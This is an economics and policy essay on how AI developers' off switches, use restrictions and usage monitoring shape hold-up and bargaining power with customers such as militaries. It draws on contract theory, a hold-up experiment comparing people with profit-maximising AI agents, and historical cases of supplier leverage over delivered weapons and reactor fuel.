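A supplier can also reassure customers by giving them another source for the product. Chip makers used to do this by second-sourcing, in which they licensed another company to make and sell the same chip for a royalty. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, showed why a monopolist might want the competition. Customers who must pay setup costs before using a new product fear that its price will rise afterwards. The monopolist earns more by committing itself to later competition if the setup costs are large, but can typically earn as much without the commitment if they are small. The integration example is similar, in that giving up the switch is profitable only when c is high.

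Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, models a market in which a contract can fix a product's price but not its quality, so customers expect a single supplier to let quality slip. If the supplier licenses a competitor, customers can trust that quality will be high because the two suppliers will compete on it. The extra demand can be worth more to the first supplier than the market share it gives away, even if having two producers raises the industry's costs. Shepard drew some features of the model from the semiconductor industry.

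The best-documented case is Intel's agreement with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). The facts come from an arbitrator's findings, which the Supreme Court of California accepted as correct in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994). Around 1980, Intel wanted its 8086 processor to become the market standard, which would secure sales of the chip's successors. It needed a second source, so it approached AMD. AMD had to abandon a partnership with another chip maker, Zilog, to accept. This gave AMD a hold-up problem of its own, so it insisted on a long-term arrangement.

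The ten-year contract that Intel and AMD signed in February 1982 let each become a second source for the other's products. AMD could obtain the 8086 for cash, but after 1985 it could get newer Intel chips only if Intel accepted AMD products of sufficient value in exchange. In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the only source of its next processor, the 80386. It also decided to take no more AMD products, and to hide this from AMD and the public because it feared that customers would buy less if they knew. Intel wrote in an internal note in 1985 that it didn't need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one".

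The secrecy is good evidence that Intel thought customers valued a second source. It also shows how a supplier can benefit from a commitment without keeping it. AMD believed for about two years that the agreement had a future, and its own version of the 80386 didn't appear until March 1991, when Intel's chip had already been a great success. After four and a half years of arbitration, the arbitrator awarded AMD more than $10 million for breaches involving other products, and a permanent free licence to any Intel technology in AMD's version of the chip. He refused the hundreds of millions AMD wanted in lost profits, partly because AMD had been slow to react.

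Intel had shared the old chips, so AMD could make them no matter what Intel later decided. The promise failed on the next version, which Intel still controlled. An AI developer that hands over one model's weights but reserves the right to withhold the next model would leave its customer in much the same position as AMD.

### Selling and leasing

A customer with a copy that nobody can switch off has in effect bought it, while a customer who depends on continued access is leasing. Ronald Coase's *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) gives a reason for a monopolist to prefer leasing. In his example, one person owns all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner would want to sell more to people who would pay less. Buyers who foresaw the lower price would wait for it, so the owner could not get the high price in the first place.

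Suppose a model lasts two years and costs nothing to copy. Ten customers would each pay 60 a year to use it, and another ten would each pay 25. A developer that leases the model charges 60 a year, serves only the first group and earns 1,200 in total. If it instead sells copies that it can't withdraw, it will want to sell to the second group in the second year, at 25. A customer in the first group could wait for that price and gain 35, so it will pay at most 85 for a two-year copy worth 120 to it. The developer then earns 850 in the first year and 250 in the second, for a total of 1,100, which is 100 less than it would earn by leasing.

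A developer that leases its system isn't tempted to cut its price, because a lower rent would reduce what it earns from every customer. Coase also noted that a monopolist that sells could reduce the temptation by making the product less durable or promising to buy it back. AI models lose value quickly anyway, so selling one is more like leasing it.

Coase's problem and hold-up both arise because a seller can't commit to how it will behave later, but customers hope for a lower price in Coase's problem and fear a higher one in hold-up. Which problem matters more depends on the customer. Coase's argument applies best to a standard product with many buyers who can all wait for the same price cut. A ministry with an expensive integration project has more to fear from a price rise, and a developer can negotiate with it separately.

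### Could a contract do the same job?

In the integration example, the customer spends money to make the system more valuable to the customer. Contracts handle this case fairly well. Options (rights to buy at a fixed price) and damages for breach can protect an investment that raises the investor's own value, even if the parties may renegotiate, according to research reviewed in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

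Damages don't have to be large to work. Suppose the developer would owe the customer 30 for switching the system off. If talks failed, the developer would lose 30 and the customer would receive 30, so renegotiation gives the developer 20 and the customer 80. At c = 60, each side gains 20, the same as if the developer had removed the switch. With damages of only 5, the customer would get 55, which is less than c, and wouldn't integrate. The case for removing a switch therefore depends on doubts about whether damages can be enforced. A court may be too slow to help in the middle of a military operation, or the developer's own government may order the shutdown and excuse it from paying.

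Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more general objection in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). Models of incomplete contracts assume that people can't describe future events in advance but can foresee how much they might gain or lose. Maskin and Tirole proved that foreseeing the gains and losses can make up for being unable to describe the events. The parties can agree now on a procedure for reporting what has happened, with penalties that make it in their interest to be honest. If this always worked, control rights would often be unnecessary.

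Such a procedure could apply to the developer's adaptation work, which costs 30 and adds 80 to the customer's value. The contract sets a fee of 60 if the developer does the work. If the customer denies that it was done, the developer can challenge the denial. The customer then pays a fine and may buy the improvement for 70. A customer would accept only if the improvement were really worth 80, so accepting shows that the denial was false, and the developer receives the fine. If the customer refuses, the developer pays a fine too. With large enough fines, the customer admits the truth and pays the 60, so the developer has good reason to do the work.

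The procedure fails if the parties can renegotiate. A lying customer can refuse to pay 70, wait for the test to end and then bargain for the improvement, which an equal split would price at 40, so refusal no longer proves that the improvement is worthless. Hart and Moore had suggested in 1990 that such mechanisms would have a limited role, because either side could later threaten not to trade. Their reply to Maskin and Tirole, *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), models parties who can't commit themselves not to renegotiate and don't know in advance which of many possible goods they will want to trade. As the number of possible goods grows, the best contract becomes no better than having none.

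Much of the disagreement is about whether people can bind themselves not to renegotiate. A developer can do this by removing the switch, because it can't reopen a decision about a power it no longer has. Removal is cruder than a good contract, but it doesn't depend on a court. Escrow arrangements are meant to be a compromise between the two.

### The hold-up experiments

In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested different contracts on 960 people. They studied the harder case, in which one party's investment benefits the other. Each pair of buyer and seller played once. The seller could spend 8 euros adapting a product for the buyer, which raised its value to the buyer from 10 euros to 22. Without a contract, the buyer saw whether the seller had adapted the product and then named a price, which the seller could only accept or reject. A selfish buyer would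 offer next to nothing, so a seller who expected this wouldn't adapt the product.

In other treatments, the two sides could first sign a contract with a price of 15 euros. A fixed-price contract required the buyer to pay this price whether or not the seller had adapted the product. An option let the buyer choose whether to buy at 15, with no sale otherwise. This should protect the seller, because the buyer will pay 15 for an adapted product worth 22 but not for an ordinary one worth 10. Under a renegotiable option, the buyer could decline and then offer a lower price, which in theory removes the protection.

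Yao and colleagues ran the same four treatments in October 2026 with two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and told each to maximise its side's profit. They added a version that mentioned 15 as a common but non-binding price. The agents played 1,440 games across 96 business scenarios.

| Terms | Theory predicts | People who invested | AI agents that invested |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No contract | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
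| Non-binding reference price | No investment | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

The human rates cover all pairs, including those in which someone declined to take part. About two in five sellers in the no-contract treatment invested despite having no protection, so hold-up deters people less than the theory implies. The renegotiable option raised investment by about 26 percentage points, even though the buyer could still set the price. Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that the contract gave people a benchmark for what each side was entitled to. An ordinary concern for fairness can't easily explain the rise, because it should have encouraged investment just as much without a contract.

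The AI agents showed no such effect. When Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents what they would offer for an adapted product worth $22,000, none offered more than $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit changed no investment decision under the three sets of terms they retested. When they changed the numbers so that the buyer would buy even an unadapted product, all 48 sellers declined to adapt it, so the agents weren't just applying a rule that options protect sellers.

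The renegotiable option resembles an AI developer's promise not to use an off switch it still has. Such a promise might reassure a human procurement officer but not an AI purchasing agent like those tested. The comparison is loose, though. The games were one-shot, so nobody had a reputation to lose, and the human and AI experiments used different settings and incentives. None of the treatments changed who owned anything.

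Yao and colleagues also ran a game in which the buyer invests, as the customer does in the integration example. In one scenario, a film studio could spend $30,000 on equipment that fitted only one supplier's system and raised the value of a contract from $80,000 to $167,500. When an automated seller would set the price after the investment, Opus and Sol invested nothing. When they could set the price themselves, they chose the most profitable level of investment. They did this in all 768 decisions, across 96 sets of values.

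## What does a developer gain or lose by being unable to see how its system is used?

A developer that can switch off a customer's system can demand more money to keep it running, but it needs to know how much to ask for. In the integration example, it knew that the finished system was worth 100. In practice, a developer would often learn a system's value from monitoring, because a customer that sends a model thousands of important tasks a day will probably pay a lot to keep it. A developer that keeps the switch but gives up monitoring can still demand more money, but it has to guess how much the customer would pay.

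### Pricing without seeing the customer's returns

This guesswork can make a customer more willing to invest. Krähmer (2024), in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, explains why with an example in which a product has two possible values. Suppose a system is worth 40 to a customer as delivered and 100 if an integration project succeeds. Each percentage point of probability of success costs the customer 0.3, so certain success costs 30 and leaves a surplus of 70. Once the project is over, the developer names one price, which the customer can only accept or refuse. (This gives the developer more bargaining power than the equal split did.)

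If the developer can see how the project turned out, it charges 40 after a failure and 100 after a success. The customer would never recover its investment, so it doesn't invest, and the developer earns 40.

Now suppose the developer sees neither the spending nor the result. If it always charged 40, the customer would pay for certain success, and the developer would then want to charge 100. If it always charged 100, the customer would spend nothing, and the developer would do better to charge 40. In the only stable outcome, the customer buys a 40% chance of success, and the developer charges 100 half the time and 40 the other half.

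Investment therefore rises from nothing to 12, but neither side is better off. The project adds 24 to the system's expected value, for a net gain of 12 after the investment. But 30% of the time, the project has failed and the developer asks for 100 anyway, which loses a sale worth 40. These lost sales cost 12 on average and cancel the gain.

Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, found that when the seller can make another offer after a refusal, the buyer invests efficiently as the time between offers shrinks, and the seller takes the whole surplus, which is 70 in this example. The customer, as the buyer, still gains nothing, because if it gained from integrating, it would always integrate, and a developer that knew this would charge 100.

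The customer can do better if the developer sees how much the customer spends but not whether the project succeeds. The customer can then spend slightly less than 12, so that the project's chance of success is just under 40%. The developer does best by charging 40, and the customer keeps almost 12.

| What the developer sees | Chance of success the customer buys | Customer's gain | Developer's gain |
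|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The result | 0% | 0 | 40 |
| Nothing, one offer | 40% | 0 | 40 |
| Nothing, rapid repeated offers | Almost 100% | 0 | Almost 70 |
| The spending only, one offer | Just under 40% | Almost 12 | 40 |

It therefore matters what the developer cannot see. A customer might be happy for the developer to know how many user accounts it has paid for, but not what its staff accomplish with them. Hermalin and Katz (2009), in *Information and the hold‐up problem*, found that seeing the investment itself harms the seller, helps the buyer and reduces both investment and total surplus under some conditions, but raises investment and welfare under others. One reason visibility might reduce investment, as the example suggests, is that a customer can keep the price low by visibly limiting its project.

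The table also assumes that each percentage point of success costs the same. Krähmer shows that when each point costs more than the last, the customer gains from keeping the project's result private, even if the developer can't see the spending either. Suppose the first point costs 0.3 and the cost per point rises steadily to 0.6 at a 30% chance of success. The customer stops there even if it expects a price of 40, and the developer has no reason to charge more, because a price of 100 would sell only 30% of the time. The customer gains 4.5, every sale goes through, and investment is efficient.

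The developer earns 40 in all the one-offer cases, so it benefits from being unable to monitor use only if it can collect some of the customer's gain in advance. Partial monitoring may also distort what the customer does. *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information and the Hold-up Problem* (Skrzypacz, 2004) found that people may choose investments that hide more from the other side, even when they create less value. For example, an army might build its own clumsy interface to conceal which units rely on a model.

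### Ignorance can make a threat more credible

A developer that cannot shut off its system can still threaten not to renew a contract, but monitoring can weaken that threat. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) showed that cheaper information about someone's performance can make it harder to commit to punishing poor results, because the better informed party finds reasons to forgive.

Suppose half of a developer's customers are sound and half are unsound. The developer gains 20 from renewing a sound customer's contract and loses 40 from renewing an unsound one's. Unsound customers always cause a public incident. Sound ones cause an incident 60% of the time if careless and 10% of the time if they take precautions, which cost them 5. Renewal is worth 30 to any customer.

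A developer that sees only incidents won't renew a customer's contract after one, because the customer is probably unsound. Precautions raise a sound customer's chance of renewal by 50 percentage points, which is worth 15 to the customer, so it takes them. A developer with full usage records can tell which customers are sound and will renew their contracts even after an incident. Sound customers know this, so they don't take precautions. The developer without records loses a tenth of its sound customers through bad luck, but it is still better off than the developer with records if each incident costs the developer more than 4.

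This holds only if the developer cannot bind itself to a strict renewal policy. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) point out that if two parties could commit not to renegotiate, being able to observe more facts could only improve their contract. The records must also show whether the customer is worth keeping. Records that showed only that the customer had broken the terms would make punishment more likely.

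*Incomplete Contracts and Privatization* (Schmidt, 1995) applies similar reasoning to governments. A government that owns a firm knows the firm's costs and will always subsidise it up to the efficient level of production, so the manager has no reason to cut costs. If the government sells the firm, it loses access to the accounts. It then offers a subsidy scheme under which a high-cost firm produces too little, so the new owner works to keep costs down. The government's ignorance makes the owner try harder, but production is inefficiently low when costs still turn out high. A developer would bear a similar loss each time it dropped a sound customer.

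Not seeing can also protect a party from being presented with an accomplished fact. *Do people make strategic commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010) describes an experiment in which one player demanded a share of a sum and a second player, before making his own demand, could commit not to look at the first. People learned to refuse the information, but only after substantial time. Similarly, a customer might start a forbidden use and count on the developer to accept it after seeing how much now depends on it. That tactic is harder to use on a developer that cannot see the system, although the customer could simply tell the developer about the use.

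### When does a use restriction deter a breach?

If a customer gains 10 from a forbidden use and loses 50 if caught, a breach is worth 10 − 50p to it, where p is the probability of detection. The restriction deters the breach only if p exceeds the gain divided by the loss, which here is 20%. A customer that could easily replace the model might lose only 12, and p would then have to exceed 83%.

A developer that can't see how its system is used has to rely on other people to detect a breach. Suppose an annual audit has a 10% chance of finding the breach, an employee has a 5% chance of reporting it and a journalist has a 5% chance of uncovering it. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 19%, which is slightly too low to deter the customer. If the system runs on a classified network that the auditor cannot enter, the chance falls to about 10%,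 and the loss would have to be more than 100 to deter the customer.

Secrecy also makes a developer less likely to learn of a breach from employees or audits. Few people know what a classified system does, and those who do may face prosecution for talking about it. If the contract is secret too, an employee may not realise that a use breaches it. Even on an ordinary commercial system, an auditor depends on the records the customer keeps, and the ten business days' notice in Mistral's standard terms gives a dishonest customer time to remove evidence of a breach.

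The developer could make up for poor detection with a larger penalty. At a 2% chance of detection, any penalty above 500 would deter this breach. But an honest customer might refuse to sign such a contract for fear of a mistaken accusation, and a court might not enforce it.

A developer that cannot see how its system is used can also lose the protection that reputation and future business provide. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) studies informal agreements that the parties keep because they value the future relationship. A customer that wants the developer's next model has this kind of reason to respect a restriction, and breaking its word may also make other developers wary of it. But if nobody discovers the breach, the customer will not lose access to the next model or other developers' trust because of it.

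The secrecy that protects the customer's investment may also make its promises less credible. According to *Investing in a Relationship* (Halac, 2015), an investor whose returns are hidden can keep more of them but is less able to use informal agreements to motivate the other side. If a developer could see that a customer gained a lot from its model, it would know the customer had a lot to lose if the relationship broke down, and could trust the customer's promises more.

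### What the parties know and what a court can verify

Economists call a fact observable if the parties know it and verifiable if a court can establish it. The integration work in the earlier example was observable but not verifiable. A customer's use of an air-gapped model may be neither, because only the customer knows about it.

A developer that learns of a breach from a whistleblower may still be unable to prove it. If it has a 40% chance of learning of a breach and a 40% chance of proving one it has learned of, the customer faces a penalty only 16% of the time, which is below the 20% threshold. A court can order a customer to produce its records, but the developer needs some evidence to bring a case. When the customer is the US government, it may invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court.

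*Vertical Contracts as Strategic Commitments* (Alexander and Reiffen, 1993) argues that the terms of a contract between a manufacturer and a retailer work as a commitment only if someone can enforce them, even though rivals may be able to see them. A developer that is free to refuse a customer the next version doesn't need a court, and a well-founded suspicion of a breach may be enough for it to act. If it has promised to supply new versions for five years, it needs proof of a breach before it can refuse.

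### Lost revenue and lost knowledge

A developer that cannot measure use also has trouble charging for it. Suppose one customer uses a model heavily and would pay 100, while another uses it lightly and would pay 30. A developer that meters use can collect 130. A developer that has to charge both customers the same flat price can collect at most 100, by setting the price at 100 and losing the light user.

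A developer that cannot see how its system is used can ask customers to count their own use, as Mistral does, but then it has to deter them from underreporting. If a heavy user saves 70 by reporting light use, and an audit would catch it half the time, the loss on being caught has to exceed 140. A fixed fee avoids this problem. *Self-Enforcing Trade Credit* (Troya-Martinez, 2017) studies suppliers that cannot see how much a buyer can repay. In the best informal arrangement, the repayment is fixed, and the supplier suspends trade for a time if the buyer falls short. An AI developer could do the same by withholding new versions, although it would sometimes punish a customer that couldn't pay.

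Information about faults is harder to replace with a fee, because the developer needs the customer to report them. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, analysed how an employer can get early warning of a failing project from the person running it. The employer has to pay that person more for a failure reported in advance than for an unreported one. Reports cost the employer nothing extra if its response doesn't change the project's outcome. They become expensive if it may cancel the project, so it may do better to promise to let some losing projects continue.

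A military unit that reports a model's mistakes similarly risks losing a tool it depends on. The developer could promise to repair faults without withdrawing the model, but keeping that promise would be harmful if the fault were dangerous. The developer also cannot easily rely on customers to report their own breaches. If a customer has a 10% chance of being caught and would lose 50 if caught, it will confess only if the penalty for confessing is below 5. If detection is impossible, it will confess only if there is no penalty for doing so.

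A developer also learns from usage records which tasks its model fails at and what customers want from the next one. If it cannot see one customer's records, it can still learn most of this by monitoring many others, but a weapons laboratory's work may have no civilian equivalent. In that case, the missing information makes the next version less valuable to the laboratory, and that version may be the developer's only remaining source of bargaining power over it.

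### Is a restriction worth having if nobody can enforce it?

Some customers will obey a restriction even though they could break it undetected. A ministry's lawyers may refuse to approve a use that the contract forbids, and an official who wants it has to persuade colleagues to breach an agreement. In Hoppe and Schmitz's hold-up experiment, a contract that in theory gave sellers no protection still raised investment considerably. This suggests that people give weight to terms with no legal force, but the experiment concerned prices among strangers, so it is only weak evidence about how an army would treat a restriction.

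A restriction also gives the developer a legal ground for termination if it happens to learn of a breach. Suppose a newspaper reports a forbidden use three years into a five-year supply agreement. The developer can then stop supplying the customer if it can prove the breach, whereas without the restriction it would break the contract by withholding the next version. This right is of little use to a developer that has published its weights and has no further versions to withhold.

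Whether ignorance protects a developer from blame depends partly on how it became ignorant. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested this with 592 people in Cologne. A proposer chose between two divisions of money, one of which always paid the proposer more. That division was also better for the responder half the time and worse the other half. The responder could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

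Responders often rejected an unfavourable offer when the proposer knew it was unfavourable, but accepted almost all offers from proposers who couldn't know. When proposers could choose whether to find out, responders still tended to reject fewer unfavourable offers from those who chose not to. The difference was clearer when an attempt to find out could fail, so that responders couldn't tell whether a proposer had chosen not to know.

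A developer that never had access because of the customer's security rules may therefore attract less blame than one that removed its own monitoring. But the stakes in the experiment were small, and people may be harsher after a death. American courts can also treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. A written restriction shows that the developer objected to the use, but it is a poor defence if the developer had good reason to expect a breach and chose not to look.

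A developer that cannot see how its system is used also has no usage records to hand over if a state demands them, like an online service that holds no user data. But a restriction on use can still provoke a state, even if the developer cannot detect a breach. A customer that planned to ignore the restriction in secret would have little reason to contest it. When a state does contest one, as the US Department of War did over Claude Gov, it may object to the principle, or it may expect the restriction to constrain its own staff.

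## How much leverage did states keep over weapons and reactors they had already supplied?

A developer that can't see, stop or change a delivered system can still refuse to supply what the customer needs next. States that export fighter jets and reactor fuel have been in this position for decades. They can't take back what they have delivered, but the buyer still needs parts, fuel and data. The exporting government usually holds this leverage, and the manufacturer has to follow its decisions.

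### Iran's F-14 fighters

In 1974 the shah of Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States, with spare parts and 284 missiles, for $2 billion. According to Trench Art, 79 of the jets had arrived when the 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power and the United States imposed an arms embargo. The United States could not ground the jets, but it could withhold spare parts.

Iran kept some of its American F-14s flying for more than four decades. It still had 68 when its war with Iraq ended in 1988 and was operating about 24 in 2019, according to The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019). To maintain them, Iran set up programmes to become self-sufficient and bought parts from smugglers. *Tomcat and Mouse*, a study of this trade from 1979 to 2016, reports that efforts to stop it made up a relatively large share of American export-control enforcement. The Pentagon's own surplus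 sales were poorly controlled. According to the Arms Control Association, officials confiscated one batch of surplus fighter parts from a buyer for export violations and returned it to the surplus office, which sold it in 2005 to another company, allegedly an Iranian one. Israeli strikes may have destroyed the last of the jets in 2026, though Michigan Public (2026) reported that this was unclear.

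The embargo did weaken Iran. In a 1984 report described by The Space Review, the CIA estimated that Iran's air force was far smaller than before the revolution. The lack of parts explains only some of this decline, because Iran had also lost aircraft in the war, and its new rulers distrusted the air force because most of its pilots had trained with the Americans.

There is less evidence that the embargo changed Iran's behavior, since Iran fought Iraq for eight years without open access to American parts. The United States sold Iran F-14 parts during the Iran-Contra affair, according to Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*. In those secret arms sales of the 1980s, the United States offered parts as a reward, partly to get Iran's help in freeing American hostages in Lebanon.

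### Fuel for India's reactors at Tarapur

In 1963 the United States agreed to help build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, and to supply its fuel until 1993, according to ThePrint. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from another reactor, CIRUS. Canada had supplied that reactor, and the United States had supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India had promised both countries to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* recounts that India called the bomb a "peaceful nuclear device". The wording of the promise left India room to claim that it had kept it.

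The United States could still withhold fuel from India's Tarapur reactors. A 1978 law made nuclear exports conditional on international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites, which India refused. President Carter nevertheless granted exemptions so that deliveries could continue, and in 1980 he telephoned half a dozen senators to save a shipment of about 38 tonnes. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a historian's account, attributes the exemptions partly to India's closeness to Moscow. In July 1982 Washington itself proposed that France take over the deliveries, as India's foreign minister told the upper house of parliament that October (Rajya Sabha, 1982).

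The United States never got the inspections it wanted. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and still had nuclear material outside international inspection when President Bush announced in 2005 that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Washington may have kept some control over Tarapur's spent fuel, from which India wanted to extract plutonium. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief for the American side, argues that the United States could forbid the extraction and suspend French fuel deliveries to enforce its rights. India disagreed. The United States had also promised to supply fuel, and a supplier that breaks its promise gives the buyer a reason to drop the promises it made in return.

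Withholding supplies was more effective at slowing India down. The Wisconsin Project holds that supplier controls obstructed India's weapons programme until 1986. Even so, in the early 1980s India left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years rather than accept a peaceful-use condition on imported heavy water. Other exporters made it easier for buyers to hold out. Sarkar (2018) found in *Whack-A-Mole* that the United States only partly succeeded in getting France and West Germany to restrain their nuclear exports.

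### Ukraine in March 2025

Pressure worked much faster on Ukraine. In late February 2025, President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, quarrelled on television in the Oval Office. Days later the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing, apparently to push Zelenskyy into talks on ending the war with Russia (Lee, 2025, *US resumes Ukraine aid*). On March 11, at a meeting in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The two governments announced this and the end of both suspensions in one joint statement (Pavliuk, 2025, *US ends pause in military aid and intelligence sharing following Jeddah meeting*).

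Ukraine's existing weapons kept working. But an army can't stockpile intelligence, because a report on where enemy troops are today is of little use next week. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) gives March 3 as the start of the intelligence pause. If that date is right, the concession came eight days later.

Ukraine also conceded fairly little by accepting the ceasefire, because it would not have to stop fighting unless Moscow agreed to stop too. And because the United States suspended weapons and intelligence together, we can't tell from this case how much suspending intelligence alone would have achieved.

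### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

The suspension alarmed other countries that rely on American weapons. That March, newspapers in several European countries asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35, a stealth fighter that many of its allies fly. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Swiss defence department denied that anyone could block the jets from outside, and Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that it was possible. These denials come from the seller and from governments already committed to the jet, so they don't prove that no switch exists. However, TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of one, and nobody else has produced any.

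The buyers' dependence on American support is much better documented. TWZ, a defence news site, describes three kinds:

- **Parts and repairs.** The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, holds key data rights and limits what work others may do. Many electronic components are sealed units that the buyer has to send back to designated facilities.
- **The support network.** A system called ALIS, which a successor called ODIN is replacing, orders parts and also loads the plan for each mission onto the jet.
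- **Mission data.** These files describe enemy air defences and help the jet choose a route on which radar is least likely to detect it. An American unit programs and tests them for most foreign buyers, and US policy forbids those buyers to run independent tests outside the continental United States.

Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the data, and the United States definitively refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ. Israel, however, negotiated the right to operate outside the support network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad. A buyer could therefore bargain over control after delivery, and at least one obtained a good deal of it.

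It is less clear how long a fleet would last without support. TWZ expects that jets would soon start becoming unusable and that any still flying would be far less capable. Fortune (2025) reported a similar warning that delayed updates could leave a whole fleet inoperable. The one expulsion so far didn't test either forecast. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and blocked delivery of jets Turkey had already paid for. The threat of removal hadn't stopped the purchase. But Turkey later left the missiles inactive for fear of further sanctions and of losing other Western aircraft, according to the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023).

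Among buyers, Canada's doubts have gone furthest. It agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35s, and Prime Minister Mark Carney put the purchase under review in March 2025. By October 2026 Canada had committed to only 16, according to Buckby's *Canada Signed an Agreement to Buy 88 Lockheed Martin F-35A Fighter Jets* (2026), while the Swedish manufacturer Saab was offering its Gripen fighter with the prospect of maintenance work in Ontario. Canada received its first two F-35s that month but had still not decided how many to buy. On November 23 the Pentagon publicly criticised the review and warned that a mixed fleet could worsen Canada's personnel shortage, according to ABC News' *Pentagon sharply rebukes Canada over defense spending* (2026).

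Switzerland now expects to get about 30 F-35A jets instead of 36, mainly because of cost. Buying all 36 would cost another 1.1 billion francs (Larson, 2026, *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter*). The lower house of Switzerland's parliament refused to halt the purchase in September 2026 (SWI swissinfo.ch, 2026, *Parliament approves CHF3.4 billion for Swiss Armed Forces*). Portugal's defence minister had voiced doubts about the jet in March 2025, before Carney did, according to Gizmodo.

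Neither Canada nor Switzerland had cancelled its order outright by late 2026. Canada's review is the best evidence that distrust of the supplier can put sales at risk, but Carney began it amid American tariffs and threats to Canadian sovereignty, and the Gripen would also bring jobs, so the review doesn't isolate the effect of software control. The denial that a kill switch existed also didn't cover parts or mission data, so a buyer that feared a cut-off had nearly as much reason to worry afterwards.

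### How often do arms suppliers get their way?

These four cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor guide to how often such pressure works. In *Arms as Influence*, Sislin (1994) assembled 191 US attempts to influence recipients through arms transfers between 1950 and 1992. He tested sixteen possible explanations of success with a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome.

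Sislin counted 80 of the 191 attempts, or 42%, as successes, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that wants the United States to sell far fewer arms. The institute objects that 30 of those successes were really purchases. In 20, the United States exchanged arms for access to military bases, in five it exchanged them for raw materials, and in five it used them to encourage the country to buy more American weapons. Without those 30, the success rate is 50 out of 161, or 31%. Sislin also looked only at immediate results, so an attempt still counts as a success if the recipient gave way and then found another supplier.

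The rate could also understate suppliers' influence. A government that depends on American weapons may avoid a policy because it expects American pressure, so there is no attempt at influence to include in the rate.

U.S. attempts to influence arms recipients succeeded more often when the United States supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms, as one would expect if leverage comes from a lack of alternatives. They also succeeded more often when it used promises or rewards, though this doesn't prove that rewards work better, because a government may turn to threats only in the harder cases. Still, the pattern fits the Iran-Contra sales, and it suggests that an AI developer might get more by offering a customer the next version on good terms than by threatening to withhold it.

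Later research on military aid is less favourable to suppliers. *Bang for the Buck?* used data on events between the United States and aid recipients from 1990 to 2004 and found that, with limited exceptions, more aid was associated with less cooperation. The published version, *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, controls for how similar the two governments' preferences were, so the result isn't simply due to the United States giving aid to countries that disagreed with it. The study measures general cooperation rather than responses to particular demands, so its results can't be compared directly with Sislin's success rate. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) still treats the negative correlation as a puzzle and proposes a new explanation.

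Cutting aid has a poor record too. In 1987 and 1988 the Reagan administration cut aid in about 20 cases because it thought the recipients voted against the United States too often at the United Nations. The Cato Institute cites an analysis that found no link between the changes in aid and the recipients' votes.

### Why leverage runs down

A cut-off hurts the buyer only from the time its stocks run out until it finds a replacement. Suppose a fleet is worth 10 a month to a buyer that has parts for 6 months and would need 30 months to arrange another source. A cut-off then leaves the buyer without a working fleet for 24 months, and it loses 240. If meeting the supplier's demand would mean a loss of 150, the buyer gives in.

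If the buyer had parts for 18 months, it would lose only 120 and would refuse. A buyer can therefore reduce the supplier's leverage in advance by stockpiling parts, training its own mechanics or arranging another source. Leverage also falls during an embargo. Once the buyer in the first example has held out for more than 15 months, less than 15 months of disruption remains, so it would lose more by conceding than by waiting.

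Once the buyer has found a replacement, the supplier can't make the same threat again. The United States embargoed arms to Turkey from 1975 to 1978 over its occupation of part of Cyprus. The shortage led Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and it has since cut the imported share of its defence equipment from 70% to 30%, according to the Stimson Center. But replacement can take years, and the supplier keeps its leverage in the meantime. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote on X that a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment, TWZ reported.

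This reasoning fits the outcomes fairly well. Ukraine had no stock of fresh intelligence and gave way within days. India could wait for another fuel supplier, and the United States found one for it. Iran made its parts last for decades. But the demands also differed in size. Ukraine accepted a conditional ceasefire, whereas India would have had to open its whole nuclear programme to inspectors. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of the speed of the shortage from that of the size of the demand.

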